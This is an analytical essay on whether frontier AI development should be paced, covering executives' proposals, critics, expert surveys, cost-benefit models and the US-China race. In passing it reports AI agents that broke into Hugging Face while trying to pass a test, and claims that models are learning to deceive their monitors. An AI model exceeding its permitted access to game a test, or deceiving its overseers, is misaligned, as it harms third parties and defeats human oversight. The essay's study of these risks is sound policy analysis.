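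All four men blame competition for at least part of the problem. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Future is not yet written’*, Hassabis writes that companies are "locked in an extremely intense, multilayered commercial and geopolitical race". Yet the pre-release checks he proposes would not have covered the OpenAI research model that attacked Hugging Face, whereas Amodei's proposed checks on training and internal use would have. Altman and Brockman's plan could also cover such a model, but only if developers agreed on a threshold and kept to it. Such an agreement could hold without enforcement in the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's game-theory model, but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

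Altman has also said that companies need not wait for a law. In September he wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. He said that OpenAI now prepares a written safety argument before any large reinforcement-learning run that it expects to make a model more capable. His statement about competitive pressure is in tension with OpenAI's 2025 framework, which makes its safeguards depend partly on what rivals do.

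### Why Amodei rejects a full stop

Amodei gives three reasons for continuing to build AI: its benefits, the danger that authoritarian states will build it first, and his belief that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to think they couldn't. He objects to treating AI as a gamble with fixed odds because he thinks developers' choices determine the size of the risk.

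Mowshowitz, in his reply to the second essay, points out that the worry about authoritarian states applies to a pause by America or Anthropic alone, not to one that included everyone. He wants Amodei to say whether he would favour a pause that included everyone. In January, Amodei seemed to agree with Hassabis that a pause by all competitors would be welcome, and doubted only that anyone could enforce it. By November he called a pause "undesirable" as well as infeasible, so he should give readers a clearer answer.

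Mowshowitz's other objection is stronger. He finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks Anthropic can build very powerful AI safely, or of how the company would find out if it couldn't. Anthropic's promise to stop depends on tests to show when it should. If models are learning to deceive their monitors, as Mills's sources say, the company could miss that evidence and keep going.

Mowshowitz supports much of what Amodei proposes, including leaving companies liable for harm and letting states pass stricter rules than Congress, but he thinks the measures are too weak. A developer could satisfy the law with a risk assessment that reveals little. Mowshowitz also says that labs have so far given embedded evaluators less than the employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. If he is right, even a company that supports such access finds it hard to provide voluntarily, which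 is a good argument for requiring it by law.

### When a warning is good evidence

Courts and historians often give extra weight to a statement that harms the speaker's interests, because people rarely make one unless they believe it. This reasoning applies to AI companies' warnings only if the warnings harm the companies.

Critics offer several reasons for doubt. Scientific American notes that Anthropic talked of a pause earlier in the year, days after it had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. When a company calls its product dangerously powerful, it is also telling investors that the product is powerful. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, accused the big companies of joining a "hype train" about self-improving AI.

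Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Amodei wrote in his second essay that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own for security reasons, and that Claude had sped up the work. Shares in software companies such as Salesforce and Adobe fell that day, while Anthropic's rose 5 percent. Six days earlier, on the day of the Axios report about unsafe models, Anthropic's shares had fallen below their offering price before the market opened. Share prices move for many reasons, so neither change shows what investors thought of the warnings.

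Karpf (2026) makes a more careful criticism in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He agrees that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, and thinks Amodei means what he writes. But he argues that every proposal in the September essay would benefit Anthropic, because the company already does the testing and auditing it wants the government to require of others. He adds that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public", and Anthropic did go public in November.

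Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators can stay independent. He argues that bank supervision works because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He predicts that an evaluator with a desk at Anthropic and a fraction of an Anthropic salary will eventually apply for a job there, and he compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed. Amodei partly answers this in the second essay, where he calls for a law to require the evaluators and says that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, but he does not settle who would pay them.

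Anthropic and OpenAI are accused of hypocrisy. *Страх от загуба на контрол*, an article on a Bulgarian news site, points out that they kept releasing top models while calling for a slower pace. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. The companies reply that they promised to pace their work, not to stop it. A company that fears losing ground by slowing down alone can also keep racing while asking for a rule that binds all companies, without contradicting itself.

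The companies sometimes claim too much for that defence. It explains why Anthropic might keep up with its rivals, but not why it should pull ahead of them and, as Amodei admits, speed up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks the trade-off is bad if even the best company's precautions are inadequate, because the leader then pulls the others towards danger faster than towards safety.

Critics also have to choose between accusing executives of exaggerating the danger to sell AI and accusing them of knowingly taking a grave risk. Executives who exaggerate the danger may not believe in it, and the charge of recklessness is much stronger if they do. According to Afisha Daily's 2025 report, Amodei estimates a 10 to 25 percent chance that AI will destroy humanity, and Elon Musk estimates 20 percent. Taken at face value, these figures establish the second premise, that developers know of the risk. They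 are poor evidence of how large the risk is, since the same people have strong reasons to think their work is very important.

Anthropic's share prospectus similarly lists "existential risks to humanity" among the risks to investors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models*. Companies routinely list remote dangers to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the phrase doesn't show that Anthropic thinks a disaster is likely. But it would be hard for the company to claim later that it hadn't considered the possibility.

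### What surveys of experts show

People outside the frontier companies have less to gain from the warnings, though some depend on public concern about AI for funding. The most relevant recent survey is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). It used the Delphi method, in which experts anonymously give ratings and reasons, read one another's reasons and may then revise their ratings. In three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts considered 24 kinds of risk over the next five years.

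Assuming that organisations and governments took no further precautions, the experts rated the severity of "competitive dynamics" at 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5, tied with dangerous AI capabilities for the highest score. On average, they gave competitive dynamics a 16.6 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm (95 percent confidence interval 12.0 to 21.6 percent) and dangerous capabilities a 21.5 percent chance.

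"Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. An expert who expected a very expensive accident could therefore give the same answer as one who expected mass death. Saeri and colleagues warn that the percentages summarise beliefs and are not measured frequencies. The categories also overlap, so adding the percentages would count some disasters twice.

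The survey supports the fourth premise less strongly than the high rating suggests. The experts read a description that defined competitive dynamics as a race that increases the risk of unsafe releases. They rated the problem as severe, but they were judging only how bad the results would be, on the assumption that racing makes AI less safe. They did not judge whether competition or something else, such as overconfidence, makes developers careless.

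They also expected mitigation to reduce the risk. With "pragmatic mitigations" in place, they gave every risk more than a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and five risks more than 10 percent. Competitive dynamics was not among those five, so their estimate for it was between 5 and 10 percent. This expert opinion supports the fifth premise, though it cannot show which law would achieve the reduction. The experts held developers and governments most responsible for reducing the risks, and considered users and the public most vulnerable to them.

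A larger survey from late 2023 found less alarm. Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences about the future of their field. The median researcher put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5 percent. About 35 percent wanted progress to slow down, 38 percent wanted it to speed up and 27 percent were happy with the pace. The field has changed a lot since then, so these answers are a poor guide to what researchers think now.

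Some prominent forecasters have become more worried. In November, METR published a report on how much AI is speeding up AI research. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #194* that Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, then warned of a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months". Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, now expects AI to begin improving itself explosively in 2027. Mowshowitz shares their concern but thinks many people have overreacted to the report and says life could still look mostly normal in 2029.

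### The sceptics' arguments

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the most detailed case against the alarm in their essay "AI as Normal Technology", published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean something like electricity, which changed nearly everything but took decades to do so, because owners had to rebuild their factories around it. Developers must likewise turn a new AI method into a product, and organisations must then learn to use and trust it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, since hospitals and power companies have laws to follow and customers to protect.

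They use this to answer the fear that a misaligned AI will seize control. A company is unlikely to hand important decisions to a system that has not worked reliably on lesser ones, so people should notice many faults before the stakes become extreme. They also argue that an AI's power depends on what people let it do, and that ordinary engineering can limit that power through restricted permissions, monitoring and fail-safes.

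"AI as Normal Technology", an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, questions whether racing inevitably lowers safety. They argue that the effect depends on the industry, and that self-driving cars show careless companies can lose out to careful ones. They also argue that a model often cannot tell a harmful request from an innocent one, because the same email could be marketing or fraud, and they would rather strengthen defences against misuse, such as spam filters and software security. They fear that restricting powerful AI to a few licensed companies would concentrate power and leave society with a few points of failure.

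Narayanan and Kapoor's position has moved closer to that of some opponents. In November 2025 they published a list of shared conclusions with Kokotajlo and others who expect much faster change. Both sides supported more transparency from developers and thought it unwise to let AI make critical decisions soon. Narayanan and Kapoor also accepted that if someone did build and deploy a much stronger form of AI, it might no longer be a normal technology.

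The incidents of 2026 fit parts of their argument. The attack on Hugging Face depended on weak isolation and missing monitoring, which ordinary engineering can improve. But it also exposed a gap in the argument, because the slow, cautious adoption of AI by hospitals and power companies offers little protection when a developer uses a new model inside its own laboratory, as OpenAI did. AI that speeds up AI research can likewise spread through a company even if the wider economy is slow to adopt it. The two sides probably differ most on how much a laboratory can achieve before it needs the outside world's cooperation.

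Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award in computer science for his work on neural networks, doubts that today's methods will lead to human-level intelligence. The Decoder reports that he dismissed the idea of general intelligence based on language models as "complete BS", and that Hassabis called him "just plain incorrect". In September 2026, the French magazine Alliancy reported that he still considered such models "not a viable path". He argues that text leaves out most of what a child learns by watching and handling things, so a system trained mainly on text lacks the reliable internal model of the world it would need to plan and to predict the results of its actions. He expects engineers to make better systems safe gradually, as they did with jet engines, and thinks that a machine can be intelligent without wanting to control anyone.

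If he is right about language models, forecasts of superintelligence within a year or two are wrong, and the case for an immediate pause is much weaker. But a model doesn't need human-level intelligence, or a desire for power, to cause serious harm. OpenAI's agents broke into another company while trying to pass a test. Whatever these systems lack, they can already do difficult work. Mills also reports that a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased Claude model to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

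Sceptics can have financial interests too. LeCun has founded a company that is developing an alternative to language models, so he gains if investors think language models are a dead end. Jensen Huang heads the chipmaker Nvidia, which sells much of the hardware that AI runs on. Tom's Hardware reports that he calls the fears a distraction. He also said that "we have to shut the labs down" if their models prove unsafe.

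## What slower development would cost

If AI is going to cure diseases and make people richer, each year of delay also harms people. They are harder to picture than the victims of an accident, because nobody can say which patients an earlier cure would have saved. But someone could accept that competition makes developers reckless and still oppose slowing them down, on the grounds that more people would die waiting.

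The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the boldest version of this argument in his October 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto". Fortune (2023) quotes his claim that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) adds that he thinks medicine is in the stone age compared with what people and machines could achieve together.

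Andreessen's word "murder" goes too far. A drug regulator that demands another year of trials lets some patients die, but few people call that murder, because the trials prevent other deaths. He could still be right that a slowdown would lead to deaths, and then what matters is whether it would prevent more deaths than it caused. Fortune replied by asking whether anyone seriously wants to slow AI in science and medicine. Few campaigners do, but a pause on frontier training would also hold back the general-purpose models that medical researchers use.

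In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) points out that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 62 million a year. He thinks superintelligence could cure all diseases and reverse ageing. If it prevented nearly all of those deaths, a one-month delay would result in about 5 million more deaths.

### Benefits measured so far

The measured benefits are much smaller and come from systems that already exist. In the MASAI trial in Sweden, researchers compared ordinary breast screening with AI-assisted screening in about 106,000 women. They reported in 2025 that radiologists using AI found 29 percent more cancers and had 44 percent fewer scans to read. In 2026 they reported that slightly fewer women in the AI group developed cancers between screenings, though the difference could have been due to chance.

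Drug discovery has produced one promising early result. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a biological target for a lung disease and design a drug for it, then tested the drug in a 12-week trial of 71 patients. The company and its partners reported in 2025 that lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres at the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres on the placebo, but the trial was too small to establish that the drug works.

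Evidence on AI's effect on productivity is mixed. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported in 2025 that an AI assistant helped about 5,000 customer-support workers resolve 15 percent more problems an hour. That year, METR asked 16 experienced programmers to complete 246 tasks, some with AI and some without. They took 19 percent longer with AI, although they believed it had made them faster. A study of 25,000 Danish workers found that AI had almost no effect on their earnings or hours. The models in all three studies are now well out of date, so the results probably understate what current ones can do.

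Most of these gains would continue during a pause in frontier training. The Swedish radiologists used a specialised program for reading scans, and customer-support workers could keep the assistant they have. Hospitals and companies could also keep finding new uses for existing models, which would take years. A pause would delay any gains that require stronger models. In medicine, these would take time to reach patients anyway because, as Bostrom notes, new treatments must go through long clinical trials.

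Customers would lose more under some rules than others. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) compares several, using much the same scenario as Gan's model of racing labs. A pause could move computing power from capability research to safety research and leave customers with as much computing power as before, though they would wait longer for better models. A stricter policy puts all computing power into safety first, then follows the usual path of development, with any spare power also going to safety. In Gan's scenario, this cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 8 percent, even if safety research is only just productive enough for the policy to work. Customers get no service for the first two years, which loses them 13 percent of the value of five years of service.

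Rules can also discourage work that they don't forbid. Gans (2024) cites a study which found that patenting on implants fell by 35 percent after it became possible that product liability would be extended. This suggests that uncertainty about the law can itself discourage innovation, though the fall in patents doesn't show how many treatments were lost.

### Weighing growth against extinction

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has tried to work out how much risk of extinction society should accept in return for faster growth. In his first model, Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year and has a 1 percent chance of ending humanity in each year of use. He says openly that he made up the risk figure. Society should keep using the AI until

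value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly risk.

The left side is about 6 in the United States today, because economists value a year of life at about $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year. The right side is 10, so the AI is worth its risk at first. As people get richer, extra money matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the left side rises. Society should stop using the AI when the left side reaches 10.

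How long that takes depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money fades as people get richer. Under logarithmic utility, each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's well-being. Consumption then has to grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, before the left side reaches 10. This takes 40 years, and by then the accumulated risk of extinction is 33 percent. The benefit fades faster with a higher coefficient of risk aversion, γ, which is 1 in the logarithmic case. If γ is 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57 percent richer and the accumulated risk is 4 percent. If γ is 3, the acceptable risk is 2 percent.

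The answer is just as sensitive to the yearly risk. If that risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the right side is 5, which is already below 6, so society should not use the AI at all.

In Jones's second model, society faces a single risk of extinction when it adopts AI, and AI can also lengthen lives. If γ is above 1, there is a limit to how much well-being money can buy. With γ at 2, even infinite wealth would justify only a 7 percent risk. This limit does not apply to longer life, because a lower death rate and a lower chance of extinction both improve a person's odds of staying alive. If AI also halved the death rate, so that people lived to 200 on average instead of 100, the acceptable risk with γ at 2 would rise from 4.9 to 29 percent.

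Jones's case for accepting a 29 percent chance of extinction compares AI with never having it, which almost nobody in Congress is proposing. This makes it a weaker argument against caution than it sounds. He notes that it may be best to wait until the risk can fall no further before applying calculations like his. Houlden has extended the model to include safety progress during a pause. According to an August 2025 correction to Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma'*, results from new code show that a pause is worthwhile in some cases.

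### How much safety a year must buy

Suppose AI would prevent 6 million deaths a year among the 8.2 billion people now alive. A one-year delay costs 6 million lives. If it also lowers the chance that AI kills everyone, it saves 8.2 billion lives multiplied by the reduction. The two are equal when the reduction is

6 million ÷ 8.2 billion = 0.07 percentage points.

In present lives alone, then, the delay pays if it cuts the chance of everyone's death by more than about 1 in 1,400. Other assumptions move the figure a long way:

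| Assumption | Reduction needed to justify a one-year delay |
|---|---|
| AI prevents 600,000 deaths a year | 0.007 points |
| AI prevents 6 million deaths a year | 0.07 points |
| AI prevents all 62 million deaths a year | 0.76 points |
| AI gives 6 million people a year 15 more years each, and the average person has 40 left | 0.03 points |
| AI prevents 6 million deaths a year, and 1.3 trillion future people also count | 0.0005 points |
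| The delay buys no safety | No delay pays |

Counting years of life lowers the threshold in the fourth row because many of the people AI saved would be old or ill. If AI would let people live for centuries, the threshold would rise, but less than one might expect, because patients who died during the delay and people killed in a catastrophe would both lose those centuries.

The fifth row assumes 130 million births a year for 10,000 years. But future people would also benefit if AI helped to prevent other disasters, such as an engineered pandemic, which it might. If those disasters had a 0.1 percent chance of ending humanity each year and AI would remove that risk, a year's delay would have to cut the risk from AI by more than 0.1 percentage points to benefit future people. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs these two kinds of danger. Binder was surprised by how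 easily accepting a risk of a few percent from AI could be a rational gamble for humanity.

The same method can be applied to Jones's second model, by comparing immediate adoption with adoption a year later:

| Risk aversion (γ) | Highest acceptable risk if the alternative is no AI, ever | Reduction needed to justify a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01, growth only | 35% | 0.7 points |
| 2, growth only | 4.9% | 0.2 points |
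| 3, growth only | 1.9% | 0.1 points |
| 2, growth and half the death rate | 29% | 0.6 points |

Someone who would accept a 29 percent risk rather than give up AI forever should still wait a year if waiting would cut the risk by one percentage point, so opponents of a short delay cannot rely on the large figures in Jones's paper.

Supporters of delay still have to show that a year of safety work would lower the chance of extinction enough, which in the original example means by about 0.07 percentage points. That is about one seventieth of the risk if the chance of extinction is 5 percent, but almost three quarters of it if the chance is 0.1 percent. Anyone who puts the chance below 0.07 percent, as some sceptics might, should reject the delay however productive safety research is. Even if the danger is large, a pause could fail to reduce it enough if developers merely wait, or if safety researchers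 lose access to the models they study.

### Waiting when harm is hard to reverse

A society that doesn't know how dangerous a technology is can sometimes learn by waiting. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy in which each sector chooses when to adopt a new technology that grows faster than the old one. The technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some sectors that have adopted it by then will be unable to switch back.

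In their example, there is initially a 20 percent chance that a disaster is coming, and if one is, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. Each year without a disaster is therefore mild evidence of safety. By their formula, the chance falls to about 8 percent after 20 such years and 3 percent after 40. If a disaster comes, half of the sectors that have adopted the technology cannot switch back. The best policy starts with the least dangerous sectors and takes about 40 years to reach every sector.

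If the new technology grows faster, the best policy is to adopt it more slowly, over almost 60 years, because a more powerful technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster growth also makes the distant future richer, so a delay of a few years loses a smaller share of the total benefit. Private firms in this model adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage (the hazard externality).

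The forty-year figure is an illustration, not a forecast. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. If people discover most faults through use, as they did with OpenAI's agents, they learn less by waiting, and limited trials would be better than a ban. The model also concerns adoption, so it supports keeping AI out of dangerous uses more directly than it supports limits on training.

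### Bostrom on when to launch

Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. If the average person has 40 years left, and superintelligence would extend that to 1,400 by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, launching it raises life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone is above 97 percent. If it added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33 percent.

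He then lets safety improve with time. His assumptions imply that the launch should wait until the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and r is the speed of safety progress. If researchers remove 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, r is 0.105 and the launch should go ahead at a risk of about 19 percent. If they remove half of it each year, the launch should wait until the risk is about 3 percent. Starting from a 20 percent risk, the best delay is eight months in the first case and 2.6 years in the second. If safety makes no progress, waiting is pointless in the model unless the risk is almost total.

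Bostrom's result depends heavily on his assumptions. He counts only people who are already alive, leaving future generations for later work, and says the paper does not by itself support any particular policy. He also initially values a year of life centuries from now as much as one next year. Discounting the future by 3 percent a year lengthens the eight-month delay to 2.6 years.

Third, his death rate is too high for short delays. A rate of 1 in 40 would mean about 205 million deaths a year, more than three times the 62 million that his own daily figure implies. With the true rate in the formula, the launch in the first case should wait until the risk is about 6 percent instead of 19. The correction would shrink over a long delay, because the people alive today would grow older and die at a higher rate.

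People would also disagree about the best launch date even if they agreed on the risk. A healthy child has far more years of life to lose from an early launch than an 80-year-old with cancer. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off favours moving sooner. In a critical reply, *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

Bostrom expects safety research to be most productive once the finished system exists and researchers can test it, so he favours reaching that point quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. An early pause could use up political support before the time when a pause would do the most good. Amodei's proposal to wait after each much more capable model fits this reasoning better than an immediate halt to all training would.

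### Computing power that piles up

Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. One is that chips and algorithms keep improving while nobody trains stronger models, which is often called an overhang. When the pause ends, developers can use all these improvements at once, and AI advances more abruptly than it would have without the pause. People would also have had less time to get used to weaker systems.

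Gan's figures show how large the effect could be. Suppose his labs pause for a year at the start of the 18-month takeoff, then return to spending half their computing power on capability research. By then they have four times as much computing power, which doubles the pace of research, so they make the same progress in about 11 months. The year-long pause therefore delays the end of the takeoff by only five months.

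The reply is that the rule can continue after the pause ends. After a year, a lab in Gan's model can follow its original 18-month path using one eighth of its computing power instead of one half. The result arrives a year late but no more abruptly than it would have without the pause, and the lab can use the rest of its computing power for safety research or serving customers. Labs can also use their growing computing power for safety during the pause.

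A faster restart isn't necessarily more dangerous in Gan's model either. Each advance in capability adds some danger, however quickly it happens, and so does each month that a dangerous model exists. Moving faster reduces only the danger that builds up over time. The overhang objection is therefore strongest if society learns to handle AI mainly by living with weaker versions of it, or if safety researchers need time with each new model.

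Short waits create little overhang. At Gan's growth rate, computing power would rise by about 26 percent during a 60-day wait and 41 percent during a 90-day wait, which would speed up research by 12 to 19 percent. A pause of several years would need a lasting limit on research afterwards. To enforce that limit, regulators would have to see how each lab divides its computing power, and a lab would have a reason to label capability research as safety work.

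## Whether restraint would hand the lead to China

American rules would not bind Chinese labs, and many opponents consider this a decisive objection. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026, as Axios reported, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." If China pulled ahead on AI, he added, "then nothing else matters". President Trump said later that month that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

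In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a 2024 essay from *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to give the leading country a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only to that of nuclear weapons. An authoritarian government could use it to conquer other countries and control its own people completely. Some supporters of restraint share this fear. Anthropic argues in *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* that democracies must lead because the leaders can shape the rules and norms that govern AI.

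The objection holds only if China is close behind, China would not slow down, and losing the lead would be worse than the risks of racing. If China were years behind, for instance, American labs could slow down for a while and still be ahead.

### How far behind China is

The best Chinese models score about as well on dozens of tests as the best American ones did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the gap at six to seven months. Both sources are sympathetic to slowing down, but David Sacks, who wants America to race, has given a similar estimate of six to nine months.

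The first claim is therefore right, at least for models that outsiders can test. The gap between the labs' strongest internal models could be larger or smaller. Test scores also leave out much of what a country needs to benefit from AI, such as the computers to run it for millions of users.

China stays close behind the United States in AI, even though 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for it. Chinese engineers have found ways to do more with fewer chips, but they also benefit from following American labs. They can use methods those labs have already proven and train their models on the answers of American ones (distillation). ChinaTalk estimates that without this help China would be 13 to 14 months behind, about twice the present gap.

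In September, American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry called the charge groundless and said that many AI companies use the technique.

The United States tries to preserve the gap mainly by controlling chip exports. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the most significant controllable factor that could let China catch up. The best chip Chinese companies may now buy is Nvidia's H200, which needs a licence. Bessent says they have ordered few H200s because China is building its own chips, which he thinks are probably many years behind (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

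Chinese companies can also rent American chips in other countries. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* describes a rule of 16 November that aims to stop this by requiring licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. China has threatened countermeasures, and one strong option is to restrict exports of the rare earths used in missiles and drones, as NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* points out.

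The effect of the controls is hard to judge because nobody can observe what China would have done without them. China is still about six months behind, almost two years after many people concluded that it had caught up. They drew that conclusion in January 2025, when DeepSeek matched a leading OpenAI model using weaker chips. The controls may have helped keep China behind, but they have not visibly widened the gap.

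Trump has not treated America's lead over China as the only thing that matters. He has suggested that America could sell China Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the best. Stricter chip controls would protect the lead without requiring any lab to take more risks, so people who care only about the lead should want those controls first.

### What a slowdown would do to the lead

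Suppose the lead is 6.5 months and Chinese labs continue at their present pace. The table shows the lead that remains after slowdowns of different lengths, in months of progress at today's speed.

| Length of slowdown | American labs stop completely | American labs go at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 5.1 months ahead | 5.8 months ahead |
| Six months | 0.5 months ahead | 3.5 months ahead |
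| Two years | 17.5 months behind | 5.5 months behind |

A six-week delay, like the one Anthropic announced for its next training run, would hardly affect the lead over China. A six-month stop would use up nearly all of it, and a two-year slowdown would lose it even if developers kept working at half speed.

The two-year figures are probably too pessimistic, because they assume that Chinese labs would advance as fast in the lead as they do when following. After catching up, they would have nothing new to copy and much less computing power than the Americans. If American labs stopped and Chinese labs fell to half speed, the results would match the right-hand column. The six-month figure for a full stop is more believable, because for most of that time Chinese labs would still have better American models to learn from.

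The effect also depends on the kind of slowdown, and ChinaTalk considers two. The first is a rule limiting what labs may use, such as computing power or AI that does AI research. ChinaTalk expects this to shrink the American lead but probably not erase it, partly because each step up in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last. A lab that gives up a large share of its computers therefore loses less ground than one might expect. Even if American labs gave up three quarters of their computing power, they would still have about four times as much as China.

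In the second, labs keep developing at full speed but test each model for longer before they release it. Chinese labs then wait longer to learn from new models, so the lead may hold or even grow. Hassabis's proposal to test models for up to 30 days before release is an example. ChinaTalk points out that this approach isn't really pacing, since capabilities inside the labs grow as fast as before. It would also do nothing about accidents inside the labs, like the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

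The effect of Amodei's speed limit is harder to estimate because the wait recurs with each new model. Suppose a lab would otherwise finish a much more capable model every four months, and all its work on capabilities stopped during a 60-day wait. Each model would then take six months, cutting the lab's speed by a third. If every American lab slowed this much and China did not, the 6.5-month lead would last about 19 months. In practice it would last longer, because the proposal forbids only the use of the new model to build the next one, so other work on capabilities could continue during the wait.

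Amodei's larger aim is harder to reconcile with the size of the lead. In his September essay he wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also insists a slowdown must not let China overtake. A lead of six or seven months is too short by itself to allow a delay of one or two years. He would need chip controls and protection against copying to widen the lead, or an agreement that slows China too.

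### Whether China would slow down

If only American labs slowed down, there is little reason to expect Chinese labs to follow voluntarily. But nobody has tested whether China would accept a slowdown that bound both countries.

Chinese law does not limit the pace of AI development in a way that would reassure an American official. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes the rules on generative AI that China adopted in July 2023. The government dropped a plan to require a licence for every service, apparently to help its industry, but kept security assessments, algorithm registration and a duty to respect "core socialist values". China therefore already regulates some AI products more strictly than the American federal government does. But these rules apply to services for the public and mostly concern the content a model may produce, so a lab can train a dangerous model for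 its own use and still comply.

Xi Jinping's statements support both readings. In April 2025 he told the Communist Party's leaders to master advanced chips and software, but also warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" from AI. In July 2026 he told a conference in Shanghai that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He was calling for AI to be shared more widely, which is different from developing it more slowly.

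China reacted badly to American calls for a slowdown. After Amodei's September essay, a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, criticised "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". But Amodei had asked for both a slowdown and continued limits on China's chips, and had written that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world. China's response shows that it dislikes a plan to keep it behind, but is much weaker evidence of how it would answer an offer of equal limits.

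Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, American officials who justify racing by saying that China is already doing so could help push China into it. Chinese officials can likewise present America as unwilling to slow down by quoting Trump, who said at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November that America opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it.

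### What has come of the dialogue

Even so, the two governments have begun to talk. On 25 September, after Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for communicating about incidents. China confirmed both the next day, but called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which otherwise match closely and set the next exchange for November.

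Bessent described the agenda in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said the two sides should have no illusions about their differences.

After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that a human must always take part in major military decisions involving AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentions this agreement. The Chinese foreign ministry said more generally that both countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* cites a narrower precedent from 2024, when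 Biden and Xi agreed that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

These results weaken the claim that China will not discuss the dangers of AI at all, but none of them limits how fast either country develops it. The next opportunity to discuss the dangers is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi expect to meet again.

### Whether a short lead is worth the risk

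Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, accepts that countries compete but disputes the case for giving up safety rules to win. He thinks it rests on three false assumptions: that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that rules slow developers enough to matter, and that arriving first makes a country safer overall.

Against the first, Abiri cites Stanford's AI Index. On a popular ranking in which users compare chatbots, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. On a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in about a year. He attributes the narrowing to falling costs, openly published models and researchers who change employers. He concludes that a lead lasts only months, and that a country which drops its safeguards accepts permanent risks for a temporary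 benefit.

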